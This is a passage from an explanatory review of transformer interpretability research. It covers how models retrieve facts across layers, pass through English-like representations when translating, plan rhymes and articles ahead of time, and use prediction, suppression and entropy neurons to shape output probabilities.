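When the model has to supply the fact itself, the country becomes the top prediction first, and then the capital abruptly replaces it. Merullo and colleagues compare this to applying a function, where the model prepares the argument, Poland, and then computes get_capital(Poland). When the prompt contains the answer, the country never becomes the top prediction.

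They found the same sequence in two other tasks. In one, the prompt lists coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. It includes a solved example with the capitalised answer "Silver", so the right answer is " Brown", although the list contains " brown". The lens shows " brown" first, then " Brown". The other task asks for the past tense of 1,567 verbs, using prompts like "Today I abolish. Yesterday I", and the present tense appears before the past. Most of the models they tested showed the pattern, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to BLOOM (176 billion). The switch came at similar relative depths, roughly two thirds of the way up, and was sharper in larger models.

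In the Poland example, the MLP in layer 19 makes the switch. Merullo and colleagues stored the vector that it added, which we can call $o$, and asked whether it would do the same for other countries. If it does, the vocabulary must have a regular geometry, as in this invented example with two numbers per word:

| Word | Vector | Logit in stream (−2, −1) | Logit after adding $o$ = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
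| Poland | (1, −1) | −1 | −3 |
| Warsaw | (1, 1) | −3 | −1 |
| China | (−1, −1) | 3 | 1 |
| Beijing | (−1, 1) | 1 | 3 |

The first number encodes which country the word belongs to, and the second encodes whether the word is a country or a capital. When the stream is (−2, −1), the top prediction is "China". Adding $o$ changes only the second number and makes "Beijing" the top prediction. If the stream were (2, −1), adding the same $o$ would change the top prediction from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

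The main test needed a context that would lead the model to a country without hinting at capital cities. The researchers used nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which makes "China" the likely next word. They then replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18–23 with the vector from the Poland prompt. The right capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd on average, and it was the top token for 21.3% of countries and territories. The equivalent vectors for the other two tasks produced the capitalised word in 53.5% of cases and the right past tense in 7.8%. When the replacement failed, it most often had little effect, as in about 37% of the capital-city cases. In GPT-J, the capitalisation result was similar, but the effects on capital cities and past tenses were weaker.

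A vector that is the same for every country can't contain the name of any capital, so whatever distinguishes Beijing from Warsaw must already be in the stream. The MLP only shifts the balance from the country to the city. This would fit the earlier account, in which attention has by then delivered a vector full of facts about the subject. But the capital reached first place in only a fifth of cases, so the shared vector is probably only one part of what the model does. Merullo and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how their mechanism interacts with the one Geva and colleagues describe.

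Late MLPs seem to matter specifically when the answer isn't in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues removed MLPs starting from the last layer and compared the effect on two nearly identical versions of the colour task. In the first, the example answer is "Silver", so the model has to turn " brown" into " Brown". In the second, the example answer is "silver", so the model only has to copy " brown". With 24 of its 70 MLPs removed, BLOOM's accuracy dropped by 73 points, to 1%, on the capitalising version and by 17 points on the copying version.

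### Many layers and more than one route

Both of these accounts are from 2023 and are based mainly on GPT-2 and GPT-J. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) re-examines the first step, the processing at the subject, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, it uses 2,000 prompts that the model correctly completes with a single token, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the answer is " German".

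They used two kinds of activation patching. One, locking, copies the hidden state at the subject after a given layer into all later layers at the same position. Later layers then have no effect there, but other positions still run normally and can attend to the frozen state. The necessary processing at the subject ends at the earliest layer where the state can be locked and the model still answers " German".

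The second patch tests which of the layers up to that point the model needs. The researchers run a matching prompt about Bill Gates, for which the correct answer is " English". They feed Merkel's embedding directly into a later layer and give the layers in between the Gates states. If the answer is still " German", the model does not need the skipped layers. In the paper's illustration, the search can jump from the embedding to layer 4, but a jump to layer 5 produces " English". From the output of layer 4, it can then jump to layer 8. Repeating this yields a path in which every remaining layer is necessary.

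The team then repeated the search and let the path end anywhere in the network, which often gave a second, deeper path for the same fact. Layers count from zero, and path lengths include the embedding:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average end of the main path | layer 4.61 | layer 7.97 |
| Average length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
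| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average end of the second path | layer 13.93 | layer 18.06 |
| Average length of the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

So several layers have to process Merkel's name in turn to retrieve her mother tongue, and for most facts a different set of layers can do it too. In about a third of prompts, the beginning of the main path also worked when joined to the end of the second path. The term "non-contiguous" fits Qwen better than Llama, because two thirds of Llama's main paths skip no layers and the average path skips only 0.7.

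The second paths show what the later layers can do, but Hochman and colleagues say these paths may be leftovers from training that play no part in an ordinary run. Where the paths end also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received a frozen copy of the Merkel state instead of the Gates states, the second paths ended three to four layers later but needed nearly the same number of layers.

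Much of the older account still holds. The subject's position is essential. When Hochman and colleagues replaced the state at the end of the path, and everything above it, with the Gates states, the right answer disappeared in over 99% of cases. The necessary work at that position also still ends in the early to middle layers. But the model often doesn't follow the older account's order, in which the vector at the subject is completed before the last position reads it. When the researchers supplied only the finished vector to the later layers, with Gates states in all the earlier ones, Llama failed on 44.5% of main paths and Qwen on 56.1%. In these cases, later positions must also have used unfinished versions of the vector. About 15% of all paths needed the right information to leave the subject's position at layer 0, when the model can hardly have found the attribute. The information that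 moves that early is more likely to be about who the subject is.

The experiments patch whole layers, so they don't separate the effects of attention from those of the MLPs. They also don't show where " German" first appears. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the attribute is fully available at the end of the main path, but locking shows only that the subject's position needs no further processing. Later layers at " is" could still turn information about Merkel into " German", as the MLPs in GPT-2 Medium turn "Poland" into "Warsaw". The frozen vector isn't simply a stored name, at least not one that existing methods can read. When the team tried to make the models write out the subject's full name from the states along the path, they succeeded for only 12.9% of Llama's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's.

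Earlier research found that the best layer to edit when changing a fact in a model is often not the layer where other methods locate that fact. This may be because recalling a fact depends on several steps in sequence, so an edit can work by disrupting any necessary step, wherever the knowledge is.

### English before Chinese

Factual prompts show that the right content is present by the middle or upper layers, but they do not show whether the model determines the content before choosing the particular word. The two are hard to separate in an English prompt because the lens shows the content as the English word the model is about to produce. The capitalisation and past-tense tasks separate them a little, since the right word appears before its correct form, but translation separates them much better.

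Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama 2 models four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), to translate. They also asked the models to repeat a word and to fill a gap in a sentence, such as one about something that grows in gardens and is often given as a gift. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so that they could compare "花" with "flower" directly using the logit lens. They avoided the tuned lens because it would tend to show the Chinese word early and hide any detour through English.

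On translation and gap-filling, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The English word then rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. For translation in the 80-layer model, Wendler and colleagues describe three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens output | Leading word |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits, nearly uniform | neither |
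| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

German, French and Russian gave similar results. It is tempting to conclude that the model thinks in English and translates at the last moment, but Wendler and colleagues don't. They measured how much of the hidden state $h$ points towards vocabulary items at all. With $u_v$ for the unembedding vector of item $v$, their "token energy" $E$ is

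$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean over } v \text{ of } \cos^2(h, u_v)}{\text{mean over } v, w \text{ of } \cos^2(u_v, u_w)}$$

$E$ is 100% if the hidden state is as close to the vocabulary as a typical item is. It stayed around 20% until about layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese replaced English. During the English phase, most of the vector therefore points in directions that hardly affect the logits, and these may hold the context or the target language. Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers operate on concepts, and that English words lie closest to those concepts because nearly 90% of Llama 2's training text is English.

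A toy model whose residual stream has two numbers shows how this could happen. The first number represents the concept of a flower, and the second represents the language, with positive values for Chinese. The unembedding vectors are (1, −0.5) for "flower" and (0.6, 1) for "花". A stream of (3, 0) contains the concept but no language, and it gives logits of 3 for "flower" and 1.8 for "花", so the lens returns English. When a later layer adds (0, 2), the logits become 2 and 3.8, so the lens returns Chinese. The English word came first only because its vector lies closer to the concept, and no step involved translation.

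The lens alone can't distinguish this from a real intermediate English word. A simpler objection is that the lens shows English because the vocabulary is mostly English. This can't fully explain the Chinese results, since every Chinese word in the test had its own token. But it probably contributes in the other languages, where only 13% of the Russian words, 43% of the German and 55% of the French were single tokens. When the model only had to repeat a word, the Chinese word's probability rose with the English word's or even before it, while in the other languages English still came first. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own tokens.

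The biased-concept reading seems more likely to me than literal translation because it also explains the low token energy. On either reading, the hidden state already represents a flower about thirty layers before "花" becomes the leading prediction, so in this case the meaning comes before the form.

### Latin letters before native script

For languages with non-Latin scripts, the lens sometimes shows another intermediate form. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 7B to translate the French word for "door" into Hindi, where it is "darwaza". Between layers 20 and 29, the lens intermittently showed pieces of the Hindi word in Latin letters, such as "w" and "aza", before the Hindi characters appeared.

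To measure how common this is, Saji and colleagues searched the last ten layers of Gemma 2 9B for romanised pieces of the right word with a probability above 0.1. They found them in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. They suggest that Chinese differs because its characters don't spell out sounds and because the models have seen more Chinese text. They interpret the romanised forms as a bridge between concepts and the native script. Consistent with this, the right tokens appeared one or two layers earlier when they asked for a translation in Latin letters than when they asked for one in native script.

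There is little evidence, however, that single-token words go through a romanised stage. Most of the words in this study take several tokens, and how often romanised forms appear depends heavily on which token the model is producing. They appeared in at most about 1% of cases at any layer for the first token, but reached about 20% in most languages for the last, when the earlier pieces are already in the input and largely determine the rest. A single-token word has only a first token, so there is little reason to expect a romanised stage for it.

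The study also doesn't establish that the model uses these romanised forms to produce its output. Its patching experiment tests how the model processes input words. The team ran prompts that translate one word, copied the hidden states at that word into a prompt that translates another, and measured how often the first word's meaning came out in the second prompt's target language. The results were almost identical whether the copied word was in native script or Latin letters. So the two spellings lead to a similar representation of the meaning, but the experiment didn't alter the romanised pieces in the late layers. Removing those pieces and checking whether the native-script word still appears would test directly whether the model uses them.

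### Comparison with human speakers

Psychologists have long debated a similar order in human speech. In an influential model by Gary Dell and colleagues, a speaker naming a picture of a cat first selects the word from competitors with related meanings, then assembles its sounds. An error in the first stage can produce "dog", and an error in the second can produce "mat". Other theories differ in how strictly they separate the two stages.

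A language model has a counterpart to selection, because the candidates compete in the softmax, but it has no counterpart to assembly when the word is a single token. The whole form of " cat" is one row of the unembedding matrix, so the model doesn't have to put its letters or sounds in order. Producing a word of several tokens isn't quite comparable to assembly either, because the model produces each piece in a separate run.

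Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, used this difference to predict which of a damaged model's errors would match those of stroke patients. They added random noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that can name pictures, and compared its errors on 175 pictures with those of 88 people who had lost some of their language after a stroke. If the model selects words but has no sound stage, its errors of meaning should occur on the same pictures as the patients', but its errors of sound should not.

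The results mostly agreed. The correlation across pictures was 0.50 for correct answers and 0.32 for errors of meaning. It was 0.11 for real words that sound like the target and 0.08 for invented words unlike it, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. Invented words that resemble the target were an exception, with a correlation of 0.35, although Dell's model attributes them to the sound stage. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues take this to mean that difficulty in selecting a word also makes such errors more likely.

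The study tests which pictures cause errors, not how a word develops from layer to layer. The correlation for correct answers was highest when the noise was in layer 22 of 40, but this doesn't show that the model selects its word there. Patients and the model could both make errors on pictures that are hard to recognise, or objects that people rarely mention, even if they don't share any sequence of steps.

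## Words chosen before their position is reached

The experiments on " Paris" mostly follow the hidden state at " is", because the model outputs the word there. But hidden states can also contain information about words the model will output several tokens later.

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence from GPT-J. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with " New", " York" and " City". The researchers copied the hidden state at " in" into a run on an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model produced the same continuation. Their most successful prompt consisted of ten trained vectors instead of ordinary words. With hidden states from the middle layers, it recovered later tokens in more than 48% of cases, while a bigram table correctly predicted the token after the next one 20.1% of the time. The new run also received " New" as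 input, so " York" didn't have to come from the hidden state alone.

### Preparation or by-product

Training compares the output at each position only with the next token, so it isn't obvious why a hidden state should contain information about later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something for use at later positions, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. For example, a hidden state that represents New York City is useful for predicting " New" and also helps predict " York".

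Training can produce pre-caching because later positions read earlier hidden states through attention. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. The weights are the same everywhere, but we can count their gradients separately:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{i<j}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The first sum improves each position's own prediction. The second changes the computation at earlier positions to improve later predictions, which encourages pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained models without the second sum, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier hidden states, but training no longer adapts those states to help later predictions. The difference in loss between a myopic and an ordinary model measures how much pre-caching helps.

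An experiment with a synthetic task showed that transformers can learn to pre-cache. The model receives a random number $x_n$ at each position and usually has to return it, but with probability $p$ it must return the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model does much better if it computes each sine when the number arrives. With $p = 0.01$, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.096 and myopic training reached 1.10, while always answering zero gives 1.26. The ordinarily trained model computed the sines in advance even though about 90% of them were never needed ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$).

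The result was different on natural text. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch and reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that couldn't read earlier positions scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. At this size, breadcrumbs seem to explain most of the information about future tokens. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. But those models started from weights produced by ordinary training, so some of their gap may come from myopic training disrupting what they had already learned.

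Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third source. The same weights run at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position can also appear at others where it isn't. They also found that myopic training increased loss by more, from 2.53 to 3.29, in tiny models trained on children's stories.

Rofin and colleagues removed features from Gemma 2 2B one at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less than others to a linear predictor of future tokens. They consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, but the result is for general text, and a model might still prepare a particular word when the text requires it. How far ahead a model encodes tokens also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning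 in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from an artificial grammar encoded mainly the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths encoded tokens further ahead.

### Rhyme candidates at the line break

Rhyme is a good test of whether a model chooses a word early, because the last word of a couplet's first line restricts the last word of the second long before the model writes it. In the couplets that Ma and Rui (2026) used in *Where's the Plan?*, the rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break. They also trained linear probes to predict tokens in general text from earlier hidden states. At eight tokens ahead, these probes did no better than guessing from overall token frequencies.

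In 2025, Anthropic researchers found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a line that has to rhyme and make sense, looks for a rhyme before it reaches the end of the line. They had initially guessed that Claude wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end. The researchers used features, which are directions that a separately trained network finds in a model's activations. Each feature should respond to one concept.

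Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model could instead write "His hunger was a powerful habit". They added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. When they tried a similar change at each position of the carrot poem, only the change at the line break affected the final word.

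Suppressing a feature is better evidence than adding one, because an added feature might act through a route the model doesn't normally use. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the method may miss some of the features. Claude's weights aren't public, so outside researchers have studied open models instead.

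### Readable in three families, used in one

Ma and Rui studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. For the probing experiment, they gave the models 1,200 first lines and had them write a rhyming second line for each. They then trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at a single position.

In the largest model of each family, the probes did far better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. This difference generally grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion, while it was not clearly above zero in Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion. But attention may have copied the rhyme to the line break from the word before it, without any later position using it.

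Activation patching can test this. One pair of first lines ended in "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". Ma and Rui copied hidden states from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear", as when it ended in "appear". They used five such pairs, with 20 samples each. These are the percentages when they copied the states from every layer at one position:

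| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
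| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Qwen3, the effect at the last word rises steadily with size, but this probably reflects better rhyming rather than more planning. The two lines in a pair are identical up to their last word, so if that word is a single token, copying all its hidden states has the same effect as changing the word in the prompt, much as copying the embedding of " France" did. The column therefore largely measures how often each model finds a rhyme.

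The line-break results are more informative about planning. Only Gemma-3 27B has a substantial effect there, although probes could also decode the rhyme at that position in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. Ma and Rui conclude that every other model relies on the last word of the first line throughout. The null results don't quite prove this, because later positions can still get the old rhyme by attending directly to the original word. Blocking attention to that word while patching the line break would be a stricter test.

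### Five heads in Gemma-3 27B

Patching one layer at a time in Gemma-3 27B, which has 62 layers, showed that influence over the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. In early layers, changing the hidden state at the last word redirected the rhyme, while changing the one at the line break did not. Around layer 30, the effect at the last word dropped sharply and the effect at the line break rose, reaching a peak of 63% at layer 33. With only five prompt pairs, the 95% confidence interval for this peak is 48% to 78%.

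To find which attention heads move rhyme information to the line break, Ma and Rui ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. The top five are all in layers 28 and 30, and three of them give that word at least 95% of their attention. Replacing the outputs of the top three at the line break had almost no effect, but replacing all five produced the new rhyme in 46% of samples.

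Those replacement outputs came from a run in which other positions could also differ. In a stricter version, the researchers changed only the hidden state at the last word, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of samples, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at the best layer. Inserting the outputs of randomly chosen heads, or MLP outputs at the line break, had no effect.

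Like Gemma 3 27B, the smaller, older open model Gemma 2 9B shows this behaviour. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They took the average difference between hidden states for two sets of lines with different rhymes and added it at a single position. Adding it at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B.

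The tokenizer may contribute to the difference between families. Qwen3 and Llama-3 represent a comma followed by a line break as one token, while Gemma uses two. But a separate line-break token isn't enough to produce the effect, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also have one and show no effect there.

### Words that prepare for a later word

A word that a model chooses in advance may also affect the words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call an advance choice planning only if it has this effect. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the hidden state at "Texas" may already represent Austin, and the model may use that representation later. But "is" would follow "Texas" anyway, so this doesn't meet their definition.

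The choice between "a" and "an" can show that a model has chosen a word before reaching its position. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article depends on the noun that follows it, "accountant". In Qwen3 14B, features for "accountant" are already active at "is" and help to produce "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely in the cases that needed it. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the models had failed to produce it. The two smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a", while Qwen3 14B got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

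Maar and colleagues found the same dependence in all 23 of their models. When they steered the answer at the question mark, for example from "eye" to "heart", the article changed along with the noun. So at least for articles, a model often computes something about the noun one position earlier than next-token prediction would suggest.

The evidence for longer preparation in couplets is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 begins the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, attention brings over features for the rhyme's sounds from the end of the first line. When they replaced those features at the end of the first line with features for another sound, the model produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the steered model supply it again. It produced the new rhyme about equally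 often in both cases, so steering had apparently not made the earlier words in the line fit the new rhyme any better.

Maar and colleagues got a more positive result from a different test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in that word without steering. Every model filled in words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the second line had been written with steering towards a new rhyme, the models filled in words from the new family at a similar rate. In one example, steering towards "-ight" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

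Part of the disagreement may come from the steering vectors. Hanna and Ameisen changed features that represent sounds. Maar and colleagues averaged over whole lines ending in words like "light" and "night", so their vectors may also carry some of the meaning of those words. A line about light would then tend to end in "light" even if the model hadn't planned the rhyme.

### Layers and positions together

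These results suggest that the layers that produce a word are not always at one position. In Gemma-3 27B, the rhyme reaches the line break at layers 28 to 30, several tokens before the model uses it. Later positions can read it only in higher layers, because attention in each layer reads the output of the layer below. A lens applied at the final position would miss this earlier step. The model can also pass information through the text it writes. Once it has written "an", that token enters the next position at the first layer and rules out most nouns that begin with a consonant.

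A word may therefore settle at a low layer because the model did much of the computation for it at earlier positions, rather than because the word was easy to find. Patching every earlier position as well as every layer would help distinguish these explanations.

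## The last layers: settling on one vocabulary item

Wherever the content of the next word comes from, the model can output that word only if its vocabulary item has the highest logit. The MLPs in the later layers do much of this final selection, and researchers can study them one neuron at a time.

### How one neuron changes the logits

Between its two matrices, an MLP computes a long list of numbers, one for each neuron. With $x$ for the normalised hidden state and $\sigma$ for the nonlinear function, neuron $j$ has the activation

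$$a_j = \sigma(w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

and adds the vector $a_j\,w^{\text{out}}_j$ to the stream. The output vector $w^{\text{out}}_j$ is fixed once training ends, so the text only determines how much of it the neuron adds. Multiplying the output vector by the unembedding gives one number for every vocabulary item:

$$\Delta_j = W_U\,w^{\text{out}}_j$$

If the activation is 2, each item's logit changes by twice its entry in $\Delta_j$.

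In the three-word model, layer 3 adds (−1, 0.5) to the stream. Suppose that this comes from two neurons, each with an activation of 1:

| Neuron | Output vector | " the" | " Paris" | " London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0.5) | 0 | +1 | +0.75 |
| B | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| both | (−1, 0.5) | −1 | +1 | +0.25 |

Together, the neurons increase the lead of " Paris" over " London" by 0.75. Neuron A raises the logits of both cities and accounts for only 0.25 of this. Neuron B accounts for the other 0.5 by lowering the logit of " London", and it leaves the logit of " Paris" unchanged. If we looked only for neurons that raise the logit of " Paris", we would miss Neuron B, which contributes more to the lead.

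This way of reading MLPs comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022). They treated each MLP's output as an update to a distribution over the vocabulary and split that update into the contributions of single output vectors. Many of these vectors promote words with a recognisable theme. The team used this to almost halve the toxicity of GPT-2's output and to stop processing some tokens early, which saved 20% of the computation on average.

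Computing $\Delta_j$ amounts to applying the logit lens to one neuron, so it also ignores the final normalisation and anything later layers do in response. It is therefore most reliable near the end of the network.

### Prediction neurons and suppression neurons

A real $\Delta_j$ has tens of thousands of entries, too many to inspect by eye for every neuron. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, sorted neurons by the shape of this distribution instead. With $\mu$ and $s$ for the mean and standard deviation of the entries $\Delta_v$ over the vocabulary, they used two standard measures:

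$$\text{skew} = \frac{\text{mean}_v\,(\Delta_v-\mu)^3}{s^3}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{mean}_v\,(\Delta_v-\mu)^4}{s^4}$$

Kurtosis is high when a few entries lie far from the rest. Skew is positive if those entries lie above the mean and negative if they lie below it. Here are the values for four invented neurons and a vocabulary of 10,000 items:

| Type of neuron | Score changes | Skew | Kurtosis |
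|---|---|---|---|
| prediction | +1 for 100 items, 0 for the rest | 9.8 | 98 |
| suppression | −1 for 100 items, 0 for the rest | −9.8 | 98 |
| partition | +1 for half the items, −1 for the other half | 0 | 1 |
| no clear target | a normal distribution | 0 | 3 |

Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. Partition neurons stand out for their large variance. In GPT-2 Medium, one prediction neuron raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. One suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening bracket, and one partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of tokens that don't.

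Training seems to produce these roles consistently. The researchers compared five copies of GPT-2 Medium that started from different random weights, and looked for neurons that respond to the same text in every copy. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy passed the threshold for these "universal" neurons, but nearly all the universal neurons in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

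Some neurons raise the probability of year tokens, and others lower it. The suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token did belong to the group they suppress. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues suggest that they respond when a year is plausible but not certain. Several neurons of both kinds, with partly independent errors, could then produce a better-calibrated probability than one neuron alone. This also fits the Chinchilla experiments, in which late MLPs normally lowered the logit of the leading token.

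The definitions work best for GPT-2 and similar models, whose activations are never far below zero. Llama, Qwen and Gemma use gated MLPs, in which each activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative. When its activation is negative, a neuron with the output weights of a prediction neuron can suppress the words it would otherwise promote, so the weights alone don't determine its effect on a particular text.

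### Where they are in the network

In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network. Near the very end, the balance shifted suddenly to suppression neurons. Five Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters gave largely the same result.

Lad and colleagues applied the same definitions to 11 GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models in the 2024 version of their paper. The share of prediction neurons peaked about 85% of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons were most common in the final layers. In Phi models, prediction neurons reached nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%, several times their share in GPT-2 or Pythia. These counts are the main evidence for the last two of the four proposed stages.

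As prediction neurons become more common, the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls faster. It falls more slowly in Phi-1, which has fewer prediction neurons than the other Phi models. We'd expect both patterns if these neurons produce the prediction, but two curves that change at the same depth are weak evidence of cause. From about 90% of the depth, prediction neurons also become rarer while the divergence keeps falling, sometimes even faster than before.

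Zeroing neurons tests their effect more directly. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that zeroing the universal neurons clearly changed the output distribution, while zeroing all the others changed it very little. If universal neurons are as rare as in the earlier study, then zeroing nearly all of GPT-2's MLP neurons at once would barely change its output, which would be very surprising. The 2025 paper also found that universal neurons in early layers were particularly important, so the result isn't specific to the neurons that promote or suppress words in the last layers.

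### Predicting "-ing"

Lad and colleagues tested the idea of voting neurons on the suffix "ing". They collected passages of 24 tokens, half followed by a token ending in "ing" and half by some other token. They then trained linear probes on the activations of 32 highly active prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict which kind of token came next.

The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself. Probes on groups of prediction neurons did better than the model's average. Every group did better than any single neuron, which the researchers take as evidence that the neurons work as an ensemble.

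The comparison with the model favors the probes, because they learned to answer one yes-or-no question from labelled examples, whereas the model has to choose among 50,257 tokens. A linear probe also usually improves with more inputs, so the better results from groups of neurons show that the neurons carry partly different information, but not whether the model combines it in the same way. The success of single suppression neurons is more informative, because it shows that a neuron that lowers "-ing" tokens predicts well that one is coming.

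### Adjusting confidence

Suppression can make the final distribution sharper or flatter, depending on which word it affects. The three-word model ends with logits of 0, 5 and 3.75, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. Lowering only " London" by 1 would reduce the entropy to 0.50 bits and raise the probability of " Paris" from 0.77 to 0.90. Lowering only " Paris" by 1 would increase the entropy to 1.06 bits. " Paris" would still rank first, but with a probability of 0.56. (No vector in a two-number stream can change one of these logits alone, though real streams have far more room.)

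The entropy of the logit lens generally falls towards the end of the network, but in some Pythia models it rises again in the last layers. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons then lower the confidence of an overconfident prediction. The later term "residual calibration" fits these cases better than the earlier "residual sharpening".

A model can also change its confidence without favouring any word. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues noticed a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium with very large weights and almost no direct effect on any logit. Training penalises large weights, so the neuron presumably does something useful. It works through the final normalisation, which we can add to the three-word model along with a third number in the stream. Suppose that all three unembedding vectors have a zero in the third place, and that normalisation rescales every vector to length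 2.5. If a neuron adds (0, 0, 2.5) to the final stream, we get:

| | Final stream | After normalisation | " the" | " Paris" | " London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| without the neuron | (0, 2.5, 0) | (0, 2.5, 0) | 0 (0.01) | 5 (0.77) | 3.75 (0.22) |
| with the neuron | (0, 2.5, 2.5) | (0, 1.77, 1.77) | 0 (0.02) | 3.54 (0.69) | 2.65 (0.29) |

The neuron's vector points in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. But adding the vector makes the residual stream longer, so normalisation shrinks the stream's other components. This moves the words' probabilities closer together without changing their ranking.

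When the researchers fixed the real neuron's activation at high values, the divisor in the normalisation rose sharply and the entropy increased, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They called this neuron an entropy neuron. A second neuron, one layer below, writes in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine similarity of −0.886) and lowers the entropy. In some cases, higher activation of the entropy neuron also reduced the entropy, so the mechanism is probably more complicated than in this example.

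In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied entropy neurons further and described a second type, token frequency neurons. They observed that when a model is unsure, its output distribution tends to be closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in text. Token frequency neurons move the output towards or away from those frequencies. Because they change common and rare tokens by different amounts, they can in principle change which token ranks first, unlike an ideal entropy neuron. A similar reliance on common words may explain the model's first guesses.

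### Direction, length and the late shift

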